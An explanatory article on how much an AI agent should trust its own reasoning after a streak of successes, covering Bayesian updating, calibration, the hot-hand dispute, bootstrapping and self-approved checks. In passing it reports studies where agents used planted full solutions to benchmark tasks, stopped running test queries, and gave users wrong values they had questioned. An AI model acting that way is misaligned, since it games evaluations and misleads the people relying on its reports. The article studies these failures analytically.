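# Should an AI agent trust its own reasoning more after a streak of successes?

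## What an agent's track record is and what decision it affects

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task step by step, using tools such as database queries and code interpreters. The program keeps a written history of each attempt and its outcome. The agent's track record is the set of successes and failures that stay visible to the model, and a streak is an unbroken run of successes at the end of that record. Long tasks also bring conflicts, where the agent's own answer differs from one given by an external source, which may be a tool, a retrieved document, a user or another agent. Self-trust is the weight an agent gives its own reasoning when it decides what to believe or do. An observer can measure self-trust from the agent's behaviour without deciding whether the agent feels anything like assurance.

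Suppose a company has an agent prepare a quarterly sales report. Over 39 steps, the agent has loaded order tables, repaired dates, matched customers to regions and added up subtotals, with no visible failure. Twenty-eight of those steps are verified successes, meaning that an independent check confirmed the result (a row count matched, a test script passed). The other 11 are self-judged successes, where the agent wrote that the step was done and moved on. At step 40, it calculates the northern region's revenue as $4.18 million. It then queries a summary table that the finance department maintains and gets $4.61 million.

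At least one of the figures is wrong. The agent may have dropped a batch of orders with an unusual date format, or the finance table may count refunded orders as sales. Either mistake would explain the $430,000 gap, and the 39 clean steps don't show which one occurred. The agent can keep its own figure, adopt the table's, or spend more steps finding the cause of the gap. It has stable self-trust if the streak influences that choice only as much as the evidence from the streak warrants, and if this is still true at step 400.

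### How the agent comes to see its own record

The language model at the centre of an agent takes in text and produces more text, so it cannot query a database itself. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, writes in its guide *How tool use works*, "The model never runs anything on its own." The surrounding program sends the model the task and a list of available tools. The model replies with a structured request that names a tool and its arguments. The program runs the tool, then sends a new message containing everything so far plus the tool's output. This cycle repeats until the model replies without asking for a tool. At step 40, the model wrote a query, and the program ran it and added the result, $4.61 million, as one more line at the end of a long document.

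The model has no other memory of the earlier steps. Anthropic's *API usage primer for Claude* describes the interface as stateless, which means the program must send the full conversation every time. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the same arrangement in OpenAI's coding agent, where each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the previous one. So at step 40 the prompt contains all of steps 1 to 39, including the 11 places where the model wrote that its work was finished.

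An agent can't always keep its full track record. Every model has a context window, a maximum amount of text it can handle in one call, and Bolin notes that an agent could exhaust it by making hundreds of tool calls in a single turn. Codex therefore replaces a long history with a shorter version once the text passes a threshold, so the track record at step 40 may be a summary. If that summary includes "39 steps completed" but omits which steps a check confirmed, the agent has lost the part of its record that matters most for judging its reliability.

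*Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) defines an agent as a policy π that maps the interaction history to the next action, *a*ₜ = π(*h*ₜ). The environment then returns an observation, and the history grows. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026) writes the policy as π_θ(· | *c*) to show that behaviour depends on both the weights θ, which are the numbers set by training, and the context *c*, which is the text given to the model. Most deployed agents keep θ fixed because continual retraining is expensive and complex, and *Memento-Skills* (2026) concludes that all adaptation must then come from the input.

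This means the sales agent's 39 successes have not trained it the way practice trains a bookkeeper. Given the same text, the model is exactly as good at sums as it was at step 1. But the text has changed, and that can greatly affect how well the model performs. When Mirtaheri and colleagues placed earlier attempts from the same environment in the context of a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, its mean success over four sets of tasks rose from 28.8% to 49.4% with no change to the weights. The earlier attempts held usable information about how each environment worked. A track record is therefore both evidence about how reliable the agent is and text that changes what the model writes next. Confident prose in that record may change the model's next sentence without being evidence of reliability.

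### Four meanings of "trusting yourself more"

The claim that the agent should trust itself more after 39 good steps could be about its general reliability, whether its $4.18 million figure is correct, how much to trust that figure relative to the finance table, or whether to check it.

General reliability is the share of steps of a given kind that the agent gets right. A record of verified successes is direct evidence of it, and a short calculation with Bayes' rule shows how much the agent's estimate should change. The probability that this particular answer is right, judged from the agent's own working before it looks at the table, can differ from general reliability. Suppose the northern region sells in two currencies and none of the earlier steps involved a conversion. The agent might then reasonably put its reliability over the whole task at 95% because of the streak, but the chance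 that $4.18 million is correct at 70% because this kind of step is new.

Psychologists make the same distinction in people, between "local" confidence in one decision and "global" estimates of one's own performance. *The future of metacognition research* treats them as levels of a hierarchy, in which confidence in one exam answer feeds an estimate for the whole exam, which feeds an estimate of academic aptitude. In *Forming global estimates of self-performance from local confidence*, Rouault, Dayan and Fleming (2019) had 29 people judge which of two boxes held more dots, in easy and hard versions, with or without feedback after each choice. Feedback made no difference to accuracy, which averaged 85% on the easy tasks and 67% on the hard ones, but it strongly affected how people rated themselves. When offered a bonus for picking the task they had done better at, they more often picked a hard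 task with feedback over an easy one without it, though they had done better at the easy one. These results do not predict what a language model will do, but they show that people's global estimates can change when their accuracy does not.

The weight an agent gives its own answer against a source also depends on the source. If the agent learns that auditors confirmed the finance table yesterday, it should lean further towards the table's $4.61 million. If it learns that the table is a month out of date, it should lean back towards its own answer, even though its working is equally good in both cases. What the agent writes about the conflict doesn't always show which answer it will favour. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, corrupted the outputs of search engines, sub-agents and code executors. They found reasoning traces in which an agent questioned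 an output, even mentioned the correct value, and then gave the user the wrong one. Someone who read only the reasoning would overestimate how much such an agent trusts itself.

That leaves the willingness to skip a check, which should depend on how much work the check takes and how much harm an error would do. Tracing the $430,000 might take two more queries. If the figure is going to the company's board, those queries are worth running even if the agent is 95% sure. If it is going into a rough draft that an accountant will redo anyway, an agent that is only 70% sure might sensibly move on.

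Mirtaheri and colleagues studied a setting close to the opening case, in which agents repaired faulty database queries and could run a test query before submitting. With successful past attempts in the context, mean success rose from 28.5% to 32.7%, yet the agents increasingly submitted without running any test query as the sequence of tasks went on. Wrong submissions also became more common, because fewer attempts ended unfinished. On the last task of one sequence, none of 16 attempts ran a test query, while all 16 attempts by the same model without a history did. Testing would not have helped on that task, since every attempt in both groups failed over a row order that the instructions never specified. The drop in checking need not mean that the agents had become surer of their answers. They may have been copying the pattern of the short, successful attempts in their context.

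Stated confidence and decisions can also diverge after failures. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered models nine coding contracts in a row, each paying $1 for success and costing $1 for failure. They chose tasks that the model had a 50% chance of being able to do, and kept earlier contracts and their results in the context. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept only about half of the contracts, which is the ideal rate, but its stated probability of success fell much less. The researchers interpret this as strong risk aversion. Monitoring only the stated probabilities would have missed most of what the model had learned to do.

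### Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score

Judging an agent's confidence requires knowing what the confidence is about. At step 40 of a task, it might be the chance that a particular figure is correct or the chance that the finished report will be. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) scores each step's confidence against the outcome of the whole episode, on the grounds that the practical decision at each step is whether to trust the next action, abstain or hand over to a human. Other methods score it against whether that step was correct. An agent can score well on one measure and badly on the other, because getting step 40 right does not prevent a serious mistake at step 55.

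Calibration is how closely an agent's stated probabilities match how often the outcomes occur. If an agent gives ten answers, each with 80% confidence, and eight are right, it is well calibrated on those ten. If only five are right, it is overconfident by 30 percentage points.

Discrimination is how well confidence separates successes from failures. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It equals the probability that a randomly chosen success received higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. For example, if two successes have confidences of 0.9 and 0.6 and two failures have 0.7 and 0.3, the success has the higher confidence in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75.

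The medical guide *Developing clinical prediction models* warns that a predictor can do well on either measure and badly on the other. This matters for track records because an agent that is right on 95% of its steps and assigns 95% confidence to every one is perfectly calibrated but has an AUROC of 0.5. Its confidence matches its accuracy over the whole run but doesn't help it tell whether a particular step, such as step 40, is one of the few it got wrong. By contrast, Barkan and colleagues found that all the models they tested were overconfident, but most were better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they would pass from the ones they would fail.

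The Brier score combines both properties in one number. It is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. An agent that puts 0.9 on two answers, one right and one wrong, scores (0.01 + 0.81) / 2 = 0.41. If it had put 0.5 on both, it would have scored 0.25.

The score comes from weather forecasting. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) wanted a measure that forecasters could not improve by hedging. This score meets that requirement because an agent gets its lowest expected score by stating the true chance of success. If that chance is 0.7 and the agent states *q*, its expected score is 0.7(1 − *q*)² + 0.3*q*². This is 0.21 if the agent states 0.7 and 0.30 if it states *q* = 1.

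In Brier's worked example, it rained on 3 of 10 occasions. A forecaster with no skill at telling one occasion from another would have done best by forecasting a 30% chance of rain every time, which scores 0.21 on the modern scale. The actual forecasts, which varied with the weather, scored better, at about 0.095. (Brier's own figures, 0.42 and 0.19, are twice as large because the original formula adds the errors for rain and for no rain.) An agent that bases its confidence at step 40 only on its past success rate is like the forecaster who always says 30%. That rate is a sound starting point, but the agent can improve on it by considering the particular step.

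### Ignoring good evidence and deferring to bad evidence

The sales agent could make either error. Keeping its own figure of $4.18 million would understate revenue by $430,000 if the finance table is right, and adopting the table's figure would overstate revenue by the same amount if the agent is right.

*Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (Engländer, Althammer et al., 2026) deliberately produced the first kind of error by planting complete solutions in agents' environments and recording whether the agents found and used them. In over 90% of attempts at tasks in AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday digital chores, agents saw documentation for a command that "returns the complete solution to this task", but they used the command in fewer than 7% of attempts. Some of that restraint might come from training against cheating rather than from misjudging the evidence. But on a benchmark of command-line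 tasks, one model's use of the planted solutions rose from 11% to 37% of runs when its reasoning effort went from low to high, so its failure to use them at low effort looks more like inattention.

*Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026) examines the opposite error in a controlled comparison. The agent, its prompt and its available actions stayed the same, while the tool returned faithful evidence, misleading evidence or nothing. Agents given faithful evidence did better than agents given none, but persistently misleading evidence could make an agent do worse than if it had received nothing and relied on its own knowledge.

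If an agent raises or lowers its trust in its own reasoning in every case, it reduces one kind of error but increases the other. An agent that always sides with its own working avoids the errors in a bad finance table but doesn't correct for orders it dropped itself. Always siding with the table has the opposite effect. To reduce both errors, the agent needs information that differs between the two situations, such as whether the table includes refunds or how many orders failed to load at step 12.

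## How much a run of verified successes should raise confidence

Only 28 of the sales agent's 39 successes were verified, and only those should raise confidence much, as the next section explains. The simplest way to estimate how much is to assume that every step has the same unknown chance of success, *p*, and that the outcome of one step doesn't affect the next. Both assumptions often fail in practice, but they give a useful starting point.

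### Updating on independent outcomes

For a given *p*, the probability of a particular record with *s* successes and *f* failures is *p*ˢ(1 − *p*)ᶠ. Bayes' rule multiplies the agent's prior belief about *p* by this quantity. A convenient prior is the beta distribution, whose density is proportional to *p*ᵃ⁻¹(1 − *p*)ᵇ⁻¹, because the product is another beta distribution with *a* + *s* in place of *a* and *b* + *f* in place of *b*. Its mean is also the probability that the next step succeeds:

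(*a* + *s*) / (*a* + *b* + *s* + *f*)

In the prior, *a* and *b* work like counts of earlier successes and failures, so the prior carries as much weight as *a* + *b* earlier trials.

If *a* = *b* = 1, every value of *p* is equally likely initially, and the estimate becomes (*s* + 1) / (*s* + *f* + 2). This is the rule of succession, which Pierre-Simon Laplace introduced in the 18th century while working on the probability that the sun will rise tomorrow. An agent with this uniform prior starts at 0.5, and ten straight successes raise its estimate to 11/12, or 0.917. An agent with a prior equivalent to 100 earlier trials with an 80% success rate has *a* = 80 and *b* = 20. The same ten successes raise its estimate from 0.80 to 90/110, or 0.818. The second agent's estimate moves less because it started with more information.

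Once confidence is high, a failure moves the estimate much further than a success does. After ten successes, the agent with the uniform prior would raise its estimate from 0.917 to 0.923 on an eleventh success and lower it to 0.846 on a failure. The fall is 11 times as large as the rise, but the agent also thinks success is 11 times as likely as failure, so the expected change is zero, as it is for any Bayesian reasoner. If the agent's prior is accurate, its average confidence over many episodes should be the same at step 400 as at step 1, even though confidence rises in some episodes and falls in others. If its average confidence grows as episodes get longer, its prior is inaccurate or it is updating incorrectly.

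### What a clean record can't rule out

A high estimate of reliability can leave a lot of uncertainty about the failure rate. If the true failure rate is *x*, the chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *x*)ⁿ. With a failure rate of 10%, 30 successes in a row would happen 4.2% of the time. The usual 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the rate at which the run would have had a 5% chance of happening, which is 9.5% for 30 steps. Dividing 3 by the number of successes gives nearly the same answer.

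| Successes, no failures | Estimate from a uniform prior | Estimate from a prior worth 100 trials at 80% | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.917 | 0.818 | 26% |
| 30 | 0.969 | 0.846 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 0.990 | 0.900 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 0.997 | 0.950 | 1.0% |

A streak of successes supports less confidence when many steps remain. With a uniform prior, the chance that the next *m* steps all succeed after *n* successes is (*n* + 1) / (*n* + *m* + 1). After 28 successes, the agent should be 97% sure of the next step but only 51% sure of completing the next 28 without a failure. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) also finds, under more cautious assumptions, that confidence rises with the number of past successes and falls with the number of future successes required.

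The 95% limit uses no prior, so it ignores whatever the developers already know. But *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), a study of self-driving cars, points out that Bayesian methods normally need a complete prior distribution, and assessors rarely have grounds for one. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, use a compromise called conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports, and the method finds the most pessimistic prior that fits them.

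Suppose the developers are 80% sure that the agent's failure rate is at most 1% and can't say anything more. The worst prior that fits this puts 80% of the probability on a rate of exactly 1%, and the other 20% just above the limit they care about, say 10%. After 28 successes, their confidence that the rate is no higher than 10% is at least

0.8 × 0.99²⁸ / (0.8 × 0.99²⁸ + 0.2 × 0.9²⁸) ≈ 0.98

It was at least 0.80 before the run. So when a short streak adds to earlier testing, it can be quite informative about whether the agent is bad, but not about exactly how good it is.

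### When ten successes justify a large change

Suppose a project is equally likely to be easy, with a 98% chance of success at each step, or hard, with a 50% chance. The probability of ten straight successes is 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.82 on an easy project and 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.001 on a hard one, so the streak is about 837 times as likely if the project is easy. After seeing it, the agent should raise its estimate of success at the next step from 74% to about 98%.

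This is evidence about the project, though, rather than about the agent's ability. Another agent of the same ability that took over at step 11 should be just as optimistic, and the first agent should go back to 74% when it starts a new project. Clean data may also have made the finance department's job easier. If so, the streak is a reason to expect both the agent's figure and the table's to be right, but it gives no reason to prefer one over the other when they differ.

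### Harder steps, chosen steps and linked outcomes

The calculations so far treat the next step as one more draw from the same process, but step 40 involves the agent's first currency conversion. Engineers who assess self-driving software handle this problem by keeping separate records for narrow operating conditions. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) gives an example of such an "operational slice": dry daytime driving in a city, at a junction with traffic lights, at 10 to 15 metres per second, on version 5.2 of the software. A speed just outside that range puts the car in another slice. By that standard, the sales agent's 28 successes all belong to other slices, and it has no record on currency conversions.

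Records also need detail about what went wrong. Salako and Muhammad show that a log of failures that doesn't distinguish false alarms from missed dangers can support dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when the assessor tries to use it cautiously. An agent's log has a similar problem if the agent writes "failed" both for a query that crashed and for one that returned a wrong total, because a wrong total, unlike a crash, may go unnoticed the next time.

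A record can mislead even when every entry is accurate, because the entries may not represent all of the agent's work. Samani and Atkeson (2026), in *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility*, a review of how systems can adjust their reliance on language models, note that a system sees outcomes only for the contributions it uses or checks. For example, an agent might check all 50 of its easy steps, because those checks take little effort, and a random tenth of its 50 hard ones. If it finds 49 of the easy steps and 3 of the 5 hard ones correct, its visible success rate is 52 out of 55, or 95%. But each hard step it checked represents ten, so a better estimate is (49 + 30) / 100, or 79%. This correction, called propensity weighting, works only if the agent picked the hard steps at random and knows the probability with which it picked them. If it checked no hard steps, reweighting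 could not recover their success rate.

Retries inflate a record in a different way. Samani and Atkeson describe an experiment in which GPT-4 wrote plans for rearranging blocks and a separate program checked each plan. GPT-4's first plans were valid for 40 of 100 problems. When it could revise the rejected plans using the program's feedback, the total rose to 88. Both figures come from a reliable check, but the higher one measures GPT-4 and the checker together. If some of the sales agent's test scripts passed only on the third try, the log may still show one clean success for each. The $4.18 million figure is a first attempt, so the relevant record is how often first attempts passed.

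Outcomes may also depend on one another. Salako and Zhao explain that software failures often cluster because inputs that trigger a fault tend to arrive together or because one failure corrupts the program's internal state and causes more. Something similar can happen to the sales agent. If it dropped a batch of orders at step 12, every later subtotal uses the incomplete data, and a row count that compares two copies of that data will pass each time.

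Suppose an agent fails on 10% of steps overall, but its failures come in bursts, so that after a failure, the next step also fails 90% of the time. For the overall rate to be 10%, a step that follows a success must fail only 1.1% of the time. The chance of 30 clean steps is then about 0.9 × 0.989²⁹, or 65%, compared with 4% for an agent with the same failure rate and independent outcomes. A clean run that would be strong evidence against a 10% failure rate if outcomes were independent is almost no evidence here, because it mainly shows that a burst hasn't started. According to *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022), ignoring even slight correlations between failures can, in the worst case, lead to seriously misplaced confidence.

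Salako and Zhao also found that, in some scenarios, a run with no failures justifies less confidence than a run with a few. A likely reason is that a run with no failures gives the assessor no way to tell whether failures come in bursts. An isolated failure, with successes on both sides, is evidence that they don't, which makes the surrounding successes stronger evidence of reliability.

### When reliability changes partway

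An agent's reliability can also change during an episode, for example when a database changes format or the program replaces the detailed history with a summary. The rule of succession weights all steps equally, so its estimate adjusts slowly after a long streak. After 40 successes and then five failures in a row, an agent with a uniform prior still puts its chance of success at 41/47, or 87%.

A simple remedy is to multiply all the old counts by a discount factor each time a new outcome arrives. With a factor of 0.9, an outcome ten steps back has about a third of the weight of the latest one, and the estimate after the same 40 successes and five failures is 57%. The discounted number of successes can never exceed ten, so even a streak of 400 can't raise the estimate above 11/12. Discounting is appropriate if reliability drifts, but it wastes good evidence if reliability is stable. Samani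 and Atkeson recommend it for shifts that may come without warning. When something has visibly changed, such as the model version or the machine, they recommend recording the change and estimating reliability again.

An agent can instead model the change itself. Suppose that steps normally fail 2% of the time, that each step carries a 1% chance of a lasting switch to a bad state, and that steps in the bad state fail half the time. After a long clean run, the probability that the agent is in the bad state at the next step is about 2%. One failure raises the probability that the switch has happened to about 34%, and a second failure immediately afterwards raises it to 93%. These figures are almost the same whether the clean run lasted 50 steps or 500. An agent that dismisses two consecutive failures because of the 500 successes before them is assuming that nothing has changed, even though the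 failures are evidence that something has.

### Whether streaks carry information of their own

In the beta model, only the total numbers of successes and failures matter, so an agent with 36 successes and three failures reaches the same estimate whether the failures came first or last. An unbroken streak is extra evidence only if success makes further success more likely, or if the streak shows that the agent is in a good phase. The longest-running argument about this is about basketball, where many fans believe that a player who has just made several shots has a "hot hand" and is more likely to make the next.

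In 1985, Thomas Gilovich, Robert Vallone and Amos Tversky had 26 college players take shots, most of them 100 each, from a distance where they were expected to make about half. On average, the players made 49% of their shots after three or more hits and 45% after three or more misses, a difference that chance could easily explain. They concluded that the hot hand was a cognitive illusion, and most economists and psychologists agreed for three decades.

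Miller and Sanjurjo (2018), in *Surprised by the Hot Hand Fallacy?*, found a bias in how the 1985 study measured streaks. The bias shows up even with three flips of a fair coin, if you calculate for each possible sequence what share of the flips right after a head are also heads.

| Sequence | Flips that follow a head | Share that are heads |
|---|---|---|
| HHH | 2 | 1 |
| HHT | 2 | 1/2 |
| HTH | 1 | 0 |
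| HTT | 1 | 0 |
| THH | 1 | 1 |
| THT | 1 | 0 |
| TTH, TTT | 0 | none |

The average of the six shares is 5/12, not 1/2. The coin has no memory, and the true chance of a head after a head is still one half. As Gusfield (2018), in *Hot Hands, Streaks and Coin-flips*, explains, the lower figure comes from giving every sequence equal weight, although HHH and HHT contain two of the relevant flips and the others only one. Pooling all eight flips gives four heads, exactly half. *Alternative proof for the bias of the hot hand statistic* (2024) derives the expected share after a single success in *n* trials as

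*p* / (1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹) − (1 − *p*) / (*n* − 1)

which is 5/12 for three fair flips and gets close to *p* as *n* grows. The bias is larger for longer streaks. For a player who takes 100 shots and makes half of them at random, the expected gap between shooting after three hits and after three misses is −8 percentage points. The 1985 players had therefore beaten a coin, not matched one. When Miller and Sanjurjo corrected each player's figure, the average gap rose from 3 points to 13, and it was statistically significant.

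The evidence for that reversal was weaker than it looked. Ritzwoller and Romano (2021), in *Uncertainty in the Hot Hand Fallacy*, traced nearly all the evidence in the 1985 data to one man, Shooter 109, who missed 15 of 18 shots and then made 16 in a row. Without him, only one of their eight tests on the whole group stayed significant. They also found that none of the four experiments they examined had enough shots to detect a realistic effect, such as half the players shooting about 4 percentage points better after three hits and 4 points worse after three misses. The small samples undermine the original null result as much as the reversal, and *Randomization Inference* (2024) concludes that samples were too small across the whole literature.

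Miller and Sanjurjo (2024), in *A Cold Shower for the Hot Hand Fallacy*, accept that the reversal depended largely on one statistic and an underpowered data set. Using better tests on four controlled experiments, they report strong evidence of hot hands, including in the same players months apart. It now seems safe to say that some players are streaky, but the size of the effect for a typical player is still unsettled.

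Whether people exaggerate the effect is a separate question. The fans in the 1985 study expected a 50% shooter to make 61% of shots after a hit and 42% after a miss. *Explaining to Gilovich about the hot hand* (2015), a post on a statistics blog, accepts that fans greatly overestimate the effect. Ritzwoller and Romano are more cautious, because the survey questions were about imaginary players and their wording may have suggested the answer. *Belief Bias Identification* (2024) found in a separate experiment on how people form beliefs that the hot-hand fallacy was the most common bias among the subjects.

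The basketball dispute illustrates mistakes a developer could make when looking for streaks in an agent's logs, but it doesn't show whether language models have hot hands. Since an agent's weights are fixed, any such effect would have to come from the text in its context, which a later section covers.

Calculating the success rate after three successes in each episode and then averaging across episodes would repeat the 1985 error. Pooling the steps from all episodes creates the opposite problem. Take the easy and hard projects from earlier, where outcomes within each project are independent. In the pooled log, a success follows a success 82% of the time and follows a failure only 52% of the time. This 30-point gap arises because successes mostly come from easy projects, not because of a hot hand. Research on free throws has the same difficulty, since better shooters are more likely to make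 both shots of a pair. According to *Mapping Academic Sports Analytics* (2026), a 2010 study by Arkes designed to address this found that making one free throw raised the chance of making the next by just 2 to 3 percentage points.

A permutation test avoids both mistakes. The developer shuffles the order of outcomes within each episode many times and sees how often the shuffled logs look as streaky as the real one. The test assumes that steps don't get steadily harder or easier within an episode. By Ritzwoller and Romano's formula, it needs about 620 outcomes to have an 80% chance of detecting, at the usual 5% significance level, an agent that succeeds 55% of the time after a success and 45% after a failure. The sales agent has only 39 steps, so it can't tell from its own record whether its successes come in runs.

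The agent also shouldn't assume that its reliability is constant. *A couple of thoughts regarding the hot hand fallacy fallacy* (2018), another post on the same blog, asks why a constant chance of success should be the default when everyone accepts that players differ and that their skill changes over months and years. *Can the hot hand phenomenon be modelled?* (2023) drops that default and models a basketball team as moving between hidden hot and cold phases, much like the switch to a bad state described above. In such a model, a streak is informative because it suggests which phase the team is in now.

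### One episode or many runs

The sales agent could judge itself by its record in this episode or by the same model's results over many earlier runs. Philosophers and statisticians call this choice the reference-class problem. A narrower class resembles the present case more closely but contains fewer examples.

The episode's 28 successes are more relevant than results from other runs because they come from this company's data, with these tools, on this day. If the project is unusually easy or the database unusually messy, only the episode's record can show it. Many runs supply far more outcomes, including some from kinds of step that the episode hasn't reached, and developers can score them against known answers. They also avoid much of the dependence problem, because one bad data load can't affect a thousand separate projects. But they may come from an older version of the model or from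 tasks unlike the current one.

The beta model can use both records by setting the prior from the earlier runs and updating it on the episode. The weight of the prior should depend on how much reliability varies between projects. A beta prior with mean *m* that is worth *N* trials has a variance of *m*(1 − *m*) / (*N* + 1). Suppose the model's average success rate is 80%. If its rate on individual projects has a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, the prior is worth about 100 trials, and 28 successes raise the estimate to 84%. If the standard deviation is 20 points, the prior is worth three trials, and the same 28 successes raise the estimate to 98%. This is true even if the developers have logged 10,000 projects, because more logs help them estimate the average and the spread more precisely but don't reduce the spread itself.

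The agent can apply the same reasoning to the currency conversion at step 40. Its episode contains no earlier conversions, but suppose the model got 70% of conversions right across all its past projects, and 75% right in those where the earlier steps had gone as smoothly as they have here. Then 75% is the better starting estimate of the chance that the $4.18 million figure is correct, so the streak raises the estimate by 5 percentage points.

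## Why successes the agent judges for itself count for little

The sales agent's log has 28 verified successes and 11 other entries for steps that the agent marked done solely on its own judgment. The two kinds of entry look alike, but the verified successes are far stronger evidence.

Suppose the agent's reliability is either 0.9 or 0.6. The probability of ten verified successes in a row is 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.349 in the first case and 0.6¹⁰ ≈ 0.006 in the second, so the streak is about 58 times as likely if the reliability is 0.9. An agent that first thought the two equally likely should now be 98% sure that its reliability is 0.9.

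Now suppose only the agent checks its answers, and its check approves 95% of right answers and 90% of wrong ones. If the agent's reliability is 0.9, the chance that it approves its next answer is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.90 = 0.945. If its reliability is 0.6, the chance is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.90 = 0.93. One approval favours the higher reliability by 0.945/0.93 ≈ 1.016 to 1, and ten favour it by only about 1.17 to 1. If the two reliabilities were equally likely at the start, ten approvals would raise the probability of the higher one from 50% to 54%. The agent would need about 250 self-approved successes to provide as much evidence as ten verified ones.

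| Share of wrong answers the self-check approves | Odds for 0.9 over 0.6 after ten approvals | Probability of 0.9, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 58 to 1 | 98% |
| 10% | 33 to 1 | 97% |
| 50% | 5 to 1 | 83% |
| 90% | 1.17 to 1 | 54% |
| 95% | 1 to 1 | 50% |

(The check approves 95% of right answers in every row.)

The more the two approval rates differ, the more evidence an approval provides. When the rates are equal, as in the last row, approvals provide no evidence, however many there are. If the sales agent's self-check were as lenient as the one in the example, its 11 self-judged steps would multiply the odds by 1.19. Independent confirmation of the same steps would have multiplied the odds by about 86.

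Even a lenient check is informative when it rejects an answer. In the example, the chance of a rejection is 5.5% at the higher reliability and 7% at the lower, so a single rejection favours the lower reliability by 1.27 to 1, which outweighs ten approvals. An agent with a lenient self-check should therefore give a rejection more weight than an approval.

### A fuel gauge that certifies itself

In 2000, the philosopher Jonathan Vogel described a case in which every self-check passes. Barnett retells it in *What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?* (2013). Roxanne's car has a reliable fuel gauge, but she has no evidence that it is reliable and no other way to tell how much fuel is in the tank. On the first day the gauge reads "full", so she believes that the tank is full, and she notes that the gauge got it right. After ten days, she has recorded ten correct readings and no errors, and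 she concludes that the gauge is reliable. Philosophers call this bootstrapping. Most agree that it can't justify her conclusion, but they disagree about where it goes wrong.

Barnett argues that Roxanne's mistake is the first step, believing the reading. If she may believe both that the gauge reads "full" and that the tank is full, she can't coherently doubt that the gauge was right that day. And if she believes it was right ten days running, she can hardly doubt that it is reliable, because a gauge that picked at random among five readings would be right ten times in a row only about once in 10 million attempts. Since the conclusion is unacceptable and the later steps are hard to fault, she must not have been entitled to believe the individual readings.

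According to Barnett, a person's confidence in a gauge's reading should equal the gauge's expected reliability, which is the average of the reliabilities she thinks possible, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. For example, if a source of yes-or-no answers is equally likely to be perfect or to be guessing, its expected reliability is ½ × 1 + ½ × ½ = ¾. If she is 75% confident in each answer, she will consider the source no more reliable after a hundred answers than before the first. To be 90% confident in each, she would have to be 80% sure that the source is perfect, because 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9, and nothing has happened to justify raising that from 50%.

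The same rule applies to an agent's log. If an agent estimates its reliability at 80% and can't check a step, that step counts as 0.8 expected successes and 0.2 expected failures. Adding those fractions to the counts in the beta model leaves the estimate at 80%, as it should. But it also raises the total count by one, which makes the estimate look better supported than it is, so the agent should leave the counts unchanged.

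*Tell Me You Love Me*, by Titelbaum, offers a rival diagnosis, objecting that bootstrapping is a "no-lose investigation". Before Roxanne first looks at the gauge, she knows that nothing she will see could count against it. Titelbaum compares her to a king who wants to know whether a jester is a ladies' man. The king orders the jester to recount his conquests if he has any, and to invent convincing ones if he hasn't. The king will hear much the same stories either way, so they can't settle the question, even if every one is true.

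The two diagnoses differ on what goes wrong, but their implications for an agent's developer are compatible. Titelbaum's also suggests a quick test of any self-check. Before running the check, the developer can ask what result would make the agent record a failure. If no result would, the check's approvals belong in the last row of the table.

Titelbaum also mentions an argument by James Van Cleve that any theory strict enough to forbid bootstrapping leads to scepticism. If Roxanne needs evidence that her gauge is reliable before she can use it, she presumably needs evidence that her eyes are reliable too, and it is hard to see how she could get that without using them. This problem is serious for a general theory of human knowledge but less serious for an AI agent, because its developers can score it on tasks with known answers and give it the result as a starting estimate of its reliability.

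### Scoring disagreements in one's own favour

In 2007, the philosopher Adam Elga extended the bootstrapping objection to disagreements. In his example, two friends who regard each other as equally good judges watch a long series of horse races and decide independently which horse won each one. Nobody tells them the results. Suppose that whenever they disagree, one of them is 70% confident that she is right. Over 100 disagreements, she should then expect to have been right about 70 times. If the two were equally good, a score that high would turn up only about once in 25,000 such series, so she should conclude that she is almost certainly the better judge. But she has learned only that they disagreed. Elga calls this conclusion absurd and infers that she should have been only 50% confident each time.

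Elga's conclusion holds even if she did judge the races better than her friend, because comparing their verdicts gives her no evidence of it. The conclusion also rules out the opposite policy of assuming that her friend was usually right.

The 50% figure assumes that the friends started out as equals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* explains Elga's general rule that your confidence that you are right should equal the probability you would have given, before thinking the question through, to being right in a disagreement under those circumstances. If one friend already believed that the other is the mistaken one in 80% of their disagreements on very hot days, and the day is very hot, she should be 80% confident that she is right.

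An agent breaks this rule if it logs every conflict with a tool as a tool error. After 20 conflicts, its log would contain 20 wins for the agent and none for the tool. With a uniform prior, the agent would then put its chance of being right in the next conflict at 21/22, or about 95%. But the log would be the same if the tool had been right all 20 times. The mistake also tends to persist, because only an investigation could reveal it, and an agent that is 95% sure it is right has little reason to investigate.

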